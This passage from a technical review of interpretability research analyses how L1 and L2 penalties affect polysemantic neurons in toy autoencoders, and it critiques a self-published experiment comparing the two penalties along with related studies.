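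The L1 penalty on these activations is therefore also an L1 penalty on the weights, but only because features never occur together. If a neuron had a weight of 1 for one feature and −1 for another, and both were on, its activation would be 0. The L1 penalty on the activation would then be 0, while an L1 penalty on the weights would still be 2.

Summed over all inputs, the loss is

$$L = \sum_i \Bigl[ \bigl(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2\bigr)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)^2 + \lambda \lVert W_i \rVert_1 \Bigr].$$

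The first term is the error on the feature that is present, the second is the error on all the absent ones, and the third is the penalty. Perfect reconstruction requires every code to have length 1 and no two codes to have a positive dot product.

The network can meet these conditions by giving each feature its own neuron, but two features can also share a neuron if one has a weight of 1 and the other −1. When the first feature is on, the neuron's activation is 1, the first output is 1, and the ReLU changes the second output from −1 to 0. The L1 penalty is the same for both arrangements, so the loss is no lower with separate neurons. A third feature can't share the neuron without causing errors, because its weight would have the same sign as one of the other two.

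### How one neuron wins a feature

Gradient descent changes each code at a rate that has three parts. Leaving out a factor of 4, which only rescales λ and the training time, the rate is

$$\frac{dW_i}{dt} = \underbrace{\bigl(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2\bigr) W_i}_{\text{feature benefit}} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} \text{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)\, W_j}_{\text{interference}} \; - \; \underbrace{\lambda\, \text{sign}(W_i)}_{\text{regularisation}}.$$

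Feature benefit lengthens codes shorter than 1, interference pushes apart codes that point in similar directions, and regularisation pulls every nonzero weight toward zero with the same strength.

Interference can be set aside at first. The upward push on a weight is then proportional to its size, while the downward pull is constant, so the two balance at a threshold:

$$\theta = \frac{\lambda}{1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2}.$$

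Weights larger than θ grow and smaller ones shrink. For example, if a code has a squared length of 0.5 and λ = 0.1, then θ = 0.2. A weight of 0.3 is pushed up by 0.15 and pulled down by 0.1, so it grows at a rate of 0.05. A weight of 0.1 is pushed up by only 0.05 and pulled down by the same 0.1, so it shrinks at a rate of 0.05.

The threshold doesn't stay still. The length of the code soon settles at a level where growth and shrinkage nearly cancel, which happens when

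$$1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2 \approx \frac{\lambda \lVert W_i \rVert_1}{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta \approx \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\lVert W_i \rVert_1}.$$

λ has dropped out. The threshold is now an average of the weights' sizes in which large weights count for more, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest nonzero weight. With four weights of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, for instance, it is about 0.52, and only the largest weight grows. As weights disappear the threshold rises, until one neuron is left. This is the winner-take-all dynamic on which the whole argument rests.

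λ does determine how long the process takes. While the length of the code stays near 1, the sum of its absolute weights falls at a rate proportional to λ times its own square, which makes the sum proportional to 1/(λ*t*) after time *t*. The number of nonzero weights is roughly the square of that sum. *Incidental polysemanticity* concludes that it falls from *m* to 1 in a time of order 1/λ. For *m* = 100,000 and λ = 0.00001, the formula gives about 100 nonzero weights at *t* = 10,000 and one at *t* = 100,000, if the unknown constants are set to 1. A weaker penalty slows the process down but leads to the same single winner.

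### Friendly and hostile collisions

Interference depends on how many other codes happen to point the same way. Random codes in a space of *m* dimensions have dot products of order 1/√*m*, so the total interference on one code is of order *n*/*m*. If every code has a squared length of 0.5, a direct calculation shows that interference is half as strong as the feature benefit when *m* = *n*, and about 3 per cent as strong when there are 16 neurons per feature. Interference also fades quickly, because it pushes apart each pair of codes with a positive dot product.

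Interference returns late in training, when each code has only a few nonzero weights and two codes share one neuron. If their weights on that neuron have the same sign, the dot product is positive and both weights shrink, the smaller one faster. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the push on the 0.6 weight is 0.6 × 0.4², or 0.096, and the push on the 0.4 weight is 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.144. One of the two features, and sometimes both, is eventually no longer represented by the neuron. The post calls this a malign collision.

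If the weights have opposite signs, their dot product is negative, so the ReLU sets the interference to zero and neither feature affects the other. Both weights keep growing in magnitude, and in this "benign" collision the two features share the neuron permanently.

The number of shared neurons follows from this. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features. By symmetry, two features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability 1/*m*, and these weights have opposite signs half the time. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore

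$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \times \frac{1}{m} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

For 256 features, this gives 64 shared neurons when *m* = 256 and 4 when *m* = 4,096. In the first case, half the features share a neuron with another feature. Since no neuron holds more than two features, 64 other neurons must hold none.

When *m* = *n*, three or more features will often start out on the same neuron, so counting pairs seems too simple, but a different count gives the same answer. We can treat each neuron as having a positive and a negative place, each with room for one feature. If the *n* features end up in random places among the 2*m* available, both places on a given neuron are filled with probability about (*n*/2*m*)². Multiplying by the *m* neurons gives *n*²/4*m*.

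The researchers trained the model with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to 1/*m*, and the factor of 1/4 was about right. Lecomte added in the comments that every weight in these runs ended at zero or close to 1 or −1, so there was little doubt about which features a neuron carried. But the post proves the sparsification only for the case without interference, and it treats collisions informally. The neuron with the largest starting weight is the most likely to win a feature, but it can still lose that feature in a malign collision.

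A network with 256 features would need 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature, to bring the expected number of shared neurons down to one, and the ratio grows with the number of features. By contrast, ordinary superposition in a layer without special axes disappears once there are as many neurons as features.

The post suggests, but does not test, a less demanding remedy: duplicate a shared neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and resume training, in the hope that the two features settle on different copies. In the toy model itself, this would probably work only half the time, because two features with opposite signs don't repel each other, so each would settle on a copy at random.

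### Which measures would notice

The researchers counted neurons that carry two features. Two of the measures introduced earlier would have missed nearly all the sharing. Every shared neuron gets a perfect score *r*, because Jermyn and colleagues leave out negative responses. The other measure, the mean absolute cosine between feature directions, is averaged over all pairs of features. Two features that share a neuron have a cosine of −1, but only 1/(2*m*) of the pairs share one. With 256 features and 256 neurons, the mean is therefore 0.002, although half the features share a neuron. Random directions in the same space would score 0.05.

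### Noise instead of a penalty

According to Lecomte and colleagues, noise in the hidden layer can also cause incidental polysemanticity, as L1 regularisation can. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found that training networks on noisy data adds three implicit terms to the loss. These terms lead to neurons that fire rarely and specialise in the features with the highest variance, which makes it plausible that noise could act like a sparsity penalty.

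In the tied autoencoder with a linear hidden layer, noise that adds either +0.2 or −0.2 to each neuron can favour putting a feature on a single neuron. Independent Gaussian noise of equal strength on every neuron can't, because it has the same distribution after any rotation. Suppose an absent feature's code has length 1 and a dot product of −0.1 with the code of the feature that is present. If the absent feature's code lies on one neuron, its output is wrong by 0.1 half the time, and the mean squared error is 0.005. If the code is spread evenly over two neurons, the noise cancels half the time but adds up to 0.28 in a quarter of cases, which raises the mean squared error to 0.0084.

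The same noise also breaks the tie between sharing and not sharing in favour of sharing. When a feature is absent and has a neuron to itself, positive noise on that neuron leaks into the feature's output and causes a mean squared error of 0.02. If the absent feature instead shares a neuron with the feature that is present, its output is about −1 before the ReLU, and noise of 0.2 is far too small to raise it above zero. Under the L1 penalty, two features shared a neuron by accident and nothing separated them, but here sharing gives a lower error, as long as features occur one at a time and no biases suppress the noise.

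### The same equations with an L2 penalty

The post does not work out what happens if an L2 penalty replaces the L1 penalty, but its equations make the calculation easy. The pull on each weight becomes proportional to the weight itself. With the constant factor absorbed into λ, and interference set aside as before, the rate of change is

$$\frac{dW_i}{dt} = \bigl(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2 - \lambda\bigr) W_i.$$

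The bracket has the same value for every weight in a feature's code, so all the weights grow or shrink by the same factor and their ratios never change. There is no threshold. Growth stops when the squared length of the code reaches 1 − λ, with the code still pointing in its random starting direction. With 4,096 neurons, the typical weight would be about 0.016 and the largest about 0.06, so no neuron comes close to representing the feature on its own.

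Interference alters the directions slightly by removing the positive dot products between codes. It leaves the negative ones unchanged because the ReLU already zeroes their effect. Interference does not favour the neuron axes either.

The table compares the L1 and L2 penalties. The first two rows use a squared length of 0.5 and λ = 0.1, and the rest describe the end of training with 256 features and 4,096 neurons. The L2 values are estimates from the equations, not measurements.

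| | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of a weight of 0.3 | +0.05 | +0.12 |
| Rate of change of a weight of 0.1 | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| Neurons that carry a given feature | 1 | practically all |
| Features on a given neuron | 0, 1 or 2 | practically all |
| Neuron score *r* of a neuron in use | 1, even if two features share it | about 0.03 |
| Mean absolute cosine between features | 0.0001 | about 0.006 |

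L2 keeps any two features from getting locked to the same neuron, but it spreads every feature over the whole layer. By any count of features per neuron, the result is far more mixed than under L1, where only about four neurons carry two features. Even the mean absolute cosine is lower under L1 in this model.

Lecomte made a related point when a commenter asked why the L1 term was necessary, since a benign collision adds nothing to the loss with or without it. He replied that without the term, every neuron would have a nonzero weight for every feature, but the hidden layer would also look the same after any rotation. It would then make little sense to ask what a single neuron represents, and one would instead study the angles between the codes, which are at least 90 degrees in the best solutions. On this view, calling the L2 network's neurons polysemantic is misleading, because its features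 have well-separated directions and individual neurons are the wrong place to look for them.

So the mechanism supports only the claim that L1 can put two features on one neuron even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own, not the broader claim that L2 gives cleaner neurons.

Neither result carries over directly to a network with a ReLU in its hidden layer. A hidden ReLU never outputs a negative number, so two features could not share a neuron by using opposite signs. The post notes that its form of sharing is special, and suggests that two features might also share a neuron safely if they never appear in the same context and the network can use the context to tell them apart. It adds that L1 regularisation is uncommon in practice and is not the main reason neuron axes are special in modern networks. The post leaves open whether nonlinear activation functions and layer normalisation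 (a step that rescales a layer's activations) create a winner-take-all dynamic of their own.

### Features that occur together

The same commenter raised the most serious objection to the model, which is that no two features are ever present in the same input, so the network is never trained on inputs where sharing a neuron would hurt. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply if each feature were switched on independently with a probability that wasn't too small, and would probably fall to zero if that probability were high enough and training lasted long enough.

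Sharing a neuron causes more error when the features occur together more often. Suppose two features share a neuron with weights of 1 and −1, and both are present at full strength. Their contributions cancel, so the neuron's activation is 0 and the network returns 0 for both features, with a squared error of 2. Separate neurons would have returned both correctly. Any given pair of features occurs together in one input out of 100 if each feature is present in one out of ten, but in only one out of 4,096 if each is present in one out of 64.

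Lecomte agreed that the result was sensitive to this assumption, but defended the assumption as fairly realistic. He argued that most pairs of unrelated features very rarely occur together, and he expected the winner-take-all dynamic to dominate most of the time. He also agreed that someone should measure the effect. The commenter found the hypothesis plausible and wished the model had a setting for how often features co-occur.

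Judging by the equations, the commenter seems right about the best solution but may be too optimistic about training. Suppose L1 has already reduced two features to one shared neuron. To separate them, training would have to build up a weight for one of them on an unused neuron, starting from zero. Because the same weights encode and decode, a new weight of size *w* improves the reconstruction only in proportion to *w*², but adds to the L1 penalty in proportion to *w*. A small enough weight always adds more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error, so it shrinks back to zero, and longer training wouldn't help. Co-occurrence would have to separate the features earlier, while each still has weight on several neurons. Whether it does would depend on how often the two occur together compared with the strength of the penalty.

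A direct test would vary how often the features co-occur in this model and count the shared neurons. The nearest evidence comes from other models, and it is mixed. Elhage and colleagues saw neurons go from monosemantic to polysemantic as features became rarer, and Scherlis and colleagues found more polysemanticity with sparser inputs. Both results fit the commenter's reasoning, but they come from networks with more features than neurons, where some sharing is unavoidable.

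The toy models of Jermyn and colleagues come closer, because features co-occur in them and some have more neurons than features. Their results go against a simple version of the prediction. As features became more frequent, the number of monosemantic neurons, as measured by *r*, fell steadily, and almost none were left once the average number of features present was about twice the number of input dimensions. With 512 features in 64 dimensions, each feature would then be present in a quarter of the inputs. Larger layers had more monosemantic neurons in total, but the monosemantic fraction peaked at one neuron per feature, so spare neurons did not guarantee monosemanticity either. However, these networks receive a compressed input in which features already overlap, so frequent features interfere with one another before they reach the neurons. The results therefore have limited bearing on the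 L1 model, whose inputs are uncompressed.

In sparse autoencoders, co-occurrence can even cause mixing. Mencattini and colleagues argue that a latent becomes polysemantic when two features are often present together, whether or not they are positively correlated. For example, two independent features that are each present half the time are uncorrelated, but they occur together in a quarter of all inputs. A penalty on latents affects only how the autoencoder describes existing features, whereas the L1 penalty in the toy model acts on the network that forms them, so co-occurrence could well merge features in the autoencoder and separate them in the toy model.

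Experiments in which features never co-occur don't settle the matter either. Whittington and colleagues separated six mutually exclusive categories with an L1 penalty on activations, but with *n* = 6 and *m* = 10, the formula predicts fewer than one shared neuron. Clean separation would therefore be unsurprising even if the same mechanism were at work.

Incidental polysemanticity is also hard to recognise in a network whose features are unknown. Shi and colleagues credit the work with establishing the mechanism in stylised settings, but point out that a neuron's responses to several features don't show why it mixes them. The post raises the related question of whether the final weights are enough to tell incidental polysemanticity from superposition, or whether one needs a record of training. A toy network avoids the difficulty because the experimenter knows how many features there are. The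 toy experiment that compares L1 and L2 directly was designed to test this mechanism, and it also uses features that do occur together.

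## The experiment that compares L1 and L2 directly

*Taming Incidental Polysemanticity in Toy Models*, a self-published study by Stanley Ngugi dated 19 October 2025, tests whether the choice of weight penalty affects how much a small network with spare neurons mixes its features. Ngugi reports 17.9 per cent less "interference" between features in networks trained with an L2 penalty than in networks trained with an L1 penalty, and suggests that the assumption "sparse = interpretable" may be backwards for such networks. The study has not been peer reviewed, and Ngugi's website lists it as a technical blog post rather than a preprint. He calls it the first direct comparison of the two penalties and invites replications, but none seems to have appeared.

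### What Ngugi trained and measured

Each network has eight inputs, three hidden layers of 12 neurons and eight outputs. The inputs are the features, in groups of three, two and three. About half the features are active in any sample, and those in the same group tend to be active together. The network has to output nonlinear combinations of the features, such as products and sines, some of which cross the groups. Ngugi designed the data to make the network likely to mix features even though it has more neurons than it needs.

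He varied the penalty on the network's weights (L1 or L2), the starting weights (random or orthogonal, with perpendicular initial directions), the noise added to the hidden layer (uniform or heavy-tailed), and the activation function (ReLU or GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that lets slightly negative values through). He ran eight of the 16 possible combinations, with ten random seeds each.

After training, he fitted a sparse autoencoder with 16 latents to the activations of 12 hidden neurons. The autoencoder always had an L1 penalty on its own latents, so the experiment compares L1 and L2 only on the weights of the underlying network. In the first runs, every latent stayed at zero. He got the autoencoders working by cutting their penalty from 0.01 to 0.0001, using a leaky ReLU (which passes on 1 per cent of any negative value), starting the encoder with positive biases and standardising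 the activations.

Both of his main measures compare the autoencoder's decoder directions with one another. The mean absolute cosine is the one defined earlier. Interference is a weighted sum of squared cosines,

$$\sum_{i \neq j} I_i I_j \cos^2(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j),$$

in which the importance weights $I_i$ fall by 10 per cent from each item to the next. The results, from least interference to most, were as follows.

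| Starting weights | Noise | Penalty on weights | Activation | Mean absolute cosine | Interference | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | Heavy-tailed | L2 | GELU | 0.249 | 6.37 | 0.0021 |
| Orthogonal | Uniform | L2 | GELU | 0.252 | 6.49 | 0.0020 |
| Random | Uniform | L2 | GELU | 0.263 | 7.14 | 0.0024 |
| Orthogonal | Uniform | L1 | ReLU | 0.284 | 8.11 | 0.0044 |
| Orthogonal | Heavy-tailed | L1 | ReLU | 0.285 | 8.30 | 0.0045 |
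| Random | Heavy-tailed | L2 | ReLU | 0.284 | 8.35 | 0.0032 |
| Random | Uniform | L1 | ReLU | 0.295 | 8.70 | 0.0122 |
| Random | Heavy-tailed | L1 | ReLU | 0.306 | 9.11 | 0.0133 |

The headline figure compares the two networks with random starting weights and uniform noise, which scored 8.70 with L1 and 7.14 with L2.

### Only one pair isolates the penalty

The two networks in the headline comparison also have different activation functions. No L1 network used the GELU, so the three lowest scores could be due as much to the GELU as to L2. Only the two ReLU networks with random starting weights and heavy-tailed noise differ in the penalty alone. Between them, interference falls from 9.11 with L1 to 8.35 with L2, or by 8.3 per cent, less than half the headline figure. If the effects of the penalty and the activation function add up, the penalty accounts for 0.76 of the headline difference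 of 1.56 and the GELU for the other 0.80.

Ngugi writes that the L2 configurations consistently show lower interference, but the one L2 network with a ReLU scored slightly worse than both L1 networks with orthogonal starting weights.

The penalty strengths are also hard to compare, because he sets L2 to 0.0001 but gives no value for L1. Even with equal values, the two penalties would not be equally strong, because only the L2 pull depends on the size of the weight. He uses the Adam optimiser, and if he applied the L2 penalty through its standard weight-decay setting, a weight affected only by the penalty would shrink at a nearly constant speed, much as it would under L1.

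The training errors suggest that the L1 penalty was effectively much stronger than the L2 penalty. The L1 network's error is five times that of the L2 network in the headline pair (0.0122 against 0.0024) and four times in the clean pair. Across all eight configurations, interference and training error have a rank correlation of about 0.90. Starting the L1 network from orthogonal weights, with the penalty unchanged, cut its error by nearly two thirds and also reduced its interference. The experiment may therefore have compared networks that learned the task well with networks that learned it badly, and a weaker L1 penalty might have closed much of the gap between them.

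Changing the strength of a single penalty can alter how a network stores its features. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained toy models with 1,000 features and at most 100 dimensions under many strengths of weight decay. With little decay, the models stored nearly all the features along overlapping directions. With strong decay, they kept roughly as many features as they had dimensions. Those models had fewer dimensions than features, unlike Ngugi's, but they show why testing L1 and L2 at one strength each can't rank them. Ngugi also didn't train a network without a penalty, so even if the difference is real, we can't tell whether L1 increased the mixing or L2 reduced it.

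### Overlap between decoder directions

The networks have ReLU or GELU neurons, so their neuron axes are privileged and it makes sense to ask how many features each neuron carries. Ngugi didn't measure this. His scores depend on the angles between the autoencoder's directions, and a rotation like the one Shi and colleagues describe can make neurons polysemantic without changing those angles.

The autoencoder's directions may also not be the features. A commenter on the research post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* pointed out that an autoencoder's training data contain no information about which axes the experimenter chose as features, and that the plane spanned by two features has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes. All of those pairs would have the same mean absolute cosine. Mencattini and colleagues argue for this reason that polysemanticity is not a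 property of an autoencoder alone and can be measured only against known concepts. Ngugi knew the concepts because he made the eight features himself, but he did not compare the learned directions with them.

A comparison with random directions makes the scores even harder to interpret. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) uses the same cosine measure and gives its value for random directions in *d* dimensions as about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, which is 0.23 for 12 dimensions. All eight of Ngugi's configurations score higher than this, and the best scores 0.249. The L2 networks are therefore closer to random than the L1 networks, which doesn't mean they are better organised.

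The number of dimensions in use could alone explain the difference. Random directions score about 0.29 in eight dimensions and about 0.26 in ten, close to the headline scores of 0.295 and 0.263. Suppose an L1 network gave each of the eight features its own neuron and switched off the other four neurons. It would be perfectly monosemantic, but its activity would fill only eight dimensions, and an autoencoder that had learned nothing useful there would still score about 0.29. Ngugi does not report how many neurons stayed in use, so this is a conjecture, but his measure can't rule it out.

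A very low score would not guarantee a good autoencoder either. Liu and colleagues give a lower bound on the largest overlap in a set of directions. For 16 directions in 12 dimensions, the bound is about 0.15, so at least one pair must overlap that much, but the average overlap can be far lower. An autoencoder that learned 12 perpendicular directions and duplicated four of them would score 0.03, even if none of the 12 matched a feature.

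Interference gives little information beyond the mean absolute cosine. There are eight features but 16 latents, and no latent is matched to a particular feature. The published values roughly fit weights that fall from 1 for the first latent to 0.21 for the last. An autoencoder's latents come in no meaningful order, so if these were the weights used, they had nothing to do with importance, and random directions would score about 5.1. Interference also squares the cosines, which magnifies differences. If every cosine fell by 11.1 per cent, as the mean absolute cosine did, the sum of squares would fall by 21 per cent, so the 17.9 per cent fall in interference is much the same result on a different scale.

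Ngugi also computed a calibrated score, which compares the mean absolute cosine with 200 random permutations on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The L1 baseline scored 0.51. He interprets this as showing that the network's features are barely more organised than chance, though he also admits that the score is too noisy to be useful. The score could also mean that the autoencoder had found no structure for the measure to detect.

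The reconstruction errors give some support to that reading. They average 0.93 for the L1 baseline and 1.44 for the L2 network in the headline pair. Ngugi standardised the activations before giving them to the autoencoder, so each has a variance of about 1. If the error is an average over the 12 neurons, as "mean squared error" usually implies, always predicting the mean would give an error of about 1. The baseline autoencoder would then be hardly better than a constant and the L2 autoencoder would be worse, so we could learn almost nothing about the networks from the angles between the autoencoders' directions. If the error is instead a sum over the neurons, always predicting the mean would give an error of about 12, and the two autoencoders would miss about 8 and 12 per cent of the variance. Ngugi doesn't specify which error the post reports. Either way, the errors vary widely, and the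 baseline's standard deviation of 0.98 is larger than its mean.

Ngugi attributes the larger error under L2 to the network having more features to reconstruct. But all the networks received the same eight features, and the autoencoders used almost the same fraction of their latents in both cases (0.437 and 0.439), or about seven out of 16, for inputs with about four active features. Their codes were barely sparse compared with those of Jedryszek and Crook's language-model autoencoders, in which between 0.2 and 2 per cent of the latents are active at a time.

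### The statistics

For the headline pair, Ngugi gives t = 2.8 and p < 0.01 for interference, t = 2.1 and p = 0.04 for the mean absolute cosine, and effect sizes of about 1.5 to 1.6. The effect size here is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between seeds. With *n* seeds in each group it follows directly from *t*:

$$d = t \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

With ten seeds per group, the two effect sizes are 1.25 and 0.94. The p-values match a normal distribution, which makes them slightly too small for a sample of 20 networks. The *t* distribution gives about 0.012 and 0.05.

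The larger effect sizes may belong to a different comparison. Ngugi gives the same *t* = 2.8 for the lowest-scoring configuration against the baseline, although that difference is 50% larger. Given the spread between seeds that he reports, *t* should be at least 3.6 for that comparison, which corresponds to an effect size of 1.6.

Even with these corrections, the effect size is still large, at near 1. The more serious problem is that he reports no test for the only pair of configurations that isolates the penalty. If results varied as much between seeds in that pair as in the baseline, the difference of 0.76 would give a *t* of about 1.2, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. He also compared seven configurations with the baseline on several measures without correcting for the number of comparisons.

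### Can neurons be both distributed and specialised?

Ngugi explains his result with the winner-take-all mechanism of Lecomte and colleagues. In his account, L1 makes neurons compete until a few winners each carry several features, while L2 shrinks all the weights smoothly and encourages a distributed representation in which many neurons each encode one clear feature.

"Distributed" and "one clear feature" are in some tension. If each of the eight features uses *k* of the 12 neurons, the average neuron carries 8*k*/12 features. For every neuron to carry at most one, *k* can average no more than 1.5, so at most four features could have a second neuron. People usually mean more duplication than that by a distributed representation. If each feature used six neurons, the average neuron would carry four features. So if L2 spreads features out, it should make individual neurons more polysemantic,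 as it did in the calculation for the linear toy model. The theorems in which an L2 penalty does produce single-feature neurons mostly rely on a penalty on activity, but Ngugi penalised only the weights.

He supports his explanation with the fraction of active units, which he takes to mean that many neurons are active and each is specialised. But these units are the autoencoder's latents, not the network's neurons, and the fraction is almost identical for L1 and L2.

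The winner-take-all mechanism also fits his networks poorly. Unlike the model in *Incidental polysemanticity*, they have nonlinear hidden layers and about four active features at a time. Even ignoring these differences, that model's formula, *n*²/4*m*, predicts only about 1.3 shared neurons for eight features and 12 neurons. Finding them would require counting the features on each neuron.

Ngugi also thinks orthogonal starting weights help under L2 but conflict with L1, citing one L1 configuration in which the autoencoder's error was 4.17, with a standard deviation of 4.62. However, any conflict appeared in the autoencoder and not in the network, since both L1 networks with orthogonal starting weights had lower interference and about a third of the training error of their counterparts with random starting weights.

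### What would settle the question

Ngugi acknowledges many of the experiment's limits. The data are synthetic with correlations he designed, the importance weights are arbitrary, the network has an unusual amount of spare capacity, and the autoencoder is basic. He did not check whether people find the L2 features any clearer, which he calls "a critical missing validation", and he doesn't claim that the result applies to large language models or that L1 is wrong for sparse autoencoders. However, he advises people who plan to interpret their models to train them with L2 or a mixture dominated by L2, and one uncontrolled toy experiment is weak evidence for that advice.

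A better test would need only a toy network, and Ngugi already lists several of its parts as future work. The researcher would train networks with no penalty and with L1 and L2 penalties at many strengths, keeping everything else the same, and then compare L1 and L2 networks with equal task error instead of equal λ. The researcher should use each set of starting weights in all three conditions, so that a lucky start can't favour one of them. Running the whole set with both ReLU and GELU would isolate the effect of the activation function, and a parallel set with the penalties on activations would test the case that the theorems describe.

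Ngugi's networks have to compute products of features. A neuron that responds to two features because the task combines them isn't polysemantic in the sense of responding to unrelated things. At least one version of the test should therefore require the network only to return each feature separately, so that any sharing comes from training and not from the task. The test should also vary the number of neurons per feature and how often features occur together, from never to as often as they would if they were independent, since incidental sharing should depend on both.

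The main measurement should be the number of features each neuron responds to. The researcher can switch on each feature alone and record every neuron's response, including negative responses, which the score *r* leaves out. Counting the neurons that respond to each feature would show whether L2 spreads features out, and the angles between the feature directions would show whether a mixed layer is merely rotated. Recording the starting weights would help to identify incidental sharing.

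None of this requires an autoencoder, which could add its own mixing because co-occurring features can share a latent even when the network represents them separately. If the test includes an autoencoder, it should reconstruct the activations well before its directions are scored against the known features with P(C). The test should also count the features the autoencoder misses.

Ten seeds would be too few. If the true effect is as small as in Ngugi's one clean pair and results vary as much across seeds as in his baseline, each group needs about 60 networks for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The experiment would still take little compute, because the networks have so few neurons and train on about a thousand samples.

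## Other experiments that vary the penalty

Six other studies vary an L1 or an L2 penalty and examine how features share units or directions. Only the study by Jermyn and colleagues trains networks with more neurons than features, and it is also the only one to score each neuron by the features it responds to. Most of the others concern networks with fewer dimensions than features, where a penalty can reduce overlap just by making the network represent fewer features.

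### An L1 penalty on activations, with neurons to spare

In Jermyn and colleagues' main task, the network has to recover all 512 features from their 64-dimensional input. Even when training uses no penalty, the number of monosemantic neurons (*r* above the cut-off of 0.999) in a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons can vary widely. Networks that differed only in their learning rate reached practically the same loss, but those trained at low rates had many neurons that fired for most of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had a neuron that fell just short of the cut-off. This variation complicates comparisons between penalties, since a penalty could change the count merely by altering the course of training.

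The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias keeps a neuron from activating until its input passes a threshold. This is useful here because the features overlap in the 64 input dimensions, so a weak signal for one feature is probably interference from others. In one trained network, the neurons for a feature gave no output until the feature's strength reached about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

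Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried starting all the biases near −1, with no L1 penalty. This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tested. The starting value mattered little as long as it was below about −0.125 for features present in one input out of 64. Compared with networks whose biases started around zero, these networks had slightly higher loss with 256 to 512 neurons and slightly lower loss with more than 512.

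An L1 penalty on the activations also pushes biases down, because lowering the bias of a ReLU neuron that is firing reduces the penalty. This effect is strongest for neurons that fire often. Jermyn and colleagues trained networks with L1 penalties of several strengths, and the best of these networks had about as many monosemantic neurons as a network with negative starting biases, at a similar or slightly higher task loss. Weaker penalties left more polysemantic neurons, and stronger ones hurt task performance.

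The paper's text describes the L1 networks in this comparison as starting with biases around zero, but its list of training settings gives them a starting offset of −1. If the list were right, we could not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the biases. The text seems more likely to be correct, because a start at −1 should have made even the weakly penalised networks highly monosemantic.

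An L1 penalty increased the number of monosemantic neurons in Jermyn and colleagues' overcomplete network, whereas in *Incidental polysemanticity* it locked pairs of features to the same neuron. Two differences between the models could explain this. Jermyn and colleagues' hidden layer has a ReLU, so two features can't share a neuron harmlessly by using opposite signs. Their inputs also contain about eight features at a time, so confusing features causes errors during training.

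Even the most monosemantic networks kept a group of highly polysemantic neurons, about one for each input dimension (33 for 32 dimensions, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128). Together these neurons compute an almost linear function that slightly raises the output for every feature, which compensates for the monosemantic neurons not activating when a feature is weak. They are polysemantic because of this function, not because the network had too few neurons or an unlucky initialisation. A penalty that removed them would presumably raise the loss.

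### Weight decay on the biases

Jermyn and colleagues also report a result that looks like evidence against L2. In a harder task, a network with 2,048 ReLU neurons had to return the absolute values of 512 features, each of which could be positive or negative. They adapted the score *r* by summing each neuron's responses to a feature and to its negative. Less weight decay led to more monosemantic neurons, and the more monosemantic networks also had a lower loss.

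The decay acted only on the biases. When every bias starts at −1, no neuron fires, so the gradient is zero and the network can't learn. A little decay slowly raises the biases toward zero until neurons begin to fire. If the decay is too fast, the biases pass through the useful negative range before the network has learned the task. The same problem appeared in the simpler task when features were very rare, because the network learned more slowly. Slower decay helped there too. Jermyn and colleagues switched the decay off for the second half of training, so the finished networks were not under an L2 penalty.

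The result therefore counts against an L2 penalty that pulls biases to zero too quickly. It doesn't show what an L2 penalty on the connection weights would do. Jermyn and colleagues also ran preliminary experiments with a penalty that pulled the biases toward a negative value. These networks were more monosemantic than networks whose biases started around zero, so the value a penalty pulls the biases toward may matter more than whether the penalty is L1 or L2.

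### Discarding features to reduce overlap

Liu and colleagues show how weight decay can reduce superposition when a layer has fewer dimensions than features. Their network compresses *n* = 1,000 features into *m* = 10 to 100 dimensions and reconstructs them with a ReLU on the output. As in *Incidental polysemanticity*, the hidden layer is linear and one weight matrix *W* both encodes and decodes, with row $W_i$ storing feature *i*, so the measurements are of whole directions instead of neurons.

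At each training step, besides the usual gradient update, they change every row according to

$$W_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} W_i - \eta \gamma W_i & \text{if } \gamma \geq 0, \\[4pt] W_i - \eta \gamma W_i \left( \dfrac{1}{\lVert W_i \rVert} - 1 \right) & \text{if } \gamma < 0, \end{cases}$$

where η is the learning rate and γ sets the strength. A positive γ gives ordinary weight decay, which shortens every row. A negative γ pulls every row toward length 1, which amounts to weight growth for short rows. If η = 0.001 and a row has length 0.5, γ = 1 shortens it by 0.0005 in one step and γ = −1 lengthens it by the same amount.

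After training, the lengths of the rows cluster near 0 and 1, so most features are either stored or dropped. Liu and colleagues therefore count the features whose rows are longer than 1/2 and divide by the total:

$$\varphi_{1/2} = \frac{\text{number of features with } \lVert W_i \rVert > 1/2}{n}.$$

One experiment varied the weight decay γ from −1 to 1 and measured the fraction of features the model represented. The fraction was close to 1 when γ was small or negative. Under strong decay it fell to about *m*/*n*, where *m* is the number of dimensions and *n* the number of features, so the model represented about one feature per dimension. This pattern held for several distributions of feature frequency.

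The features that survive strong decay are the frequent ones. A row of a given length costs the same in weight decay however often its feature occurs, but a rare feature gives it few chances to reduce the error. We can estimate the cut-off for a plain L2 penalty of λ times the squared length of each row, ignoring interference. In this model, an active feature has a strength between 0 and 2, with a mean square of 4/3. For a feature with frequency *p* and a row of length *w*, storing the feature lowers the total cost if

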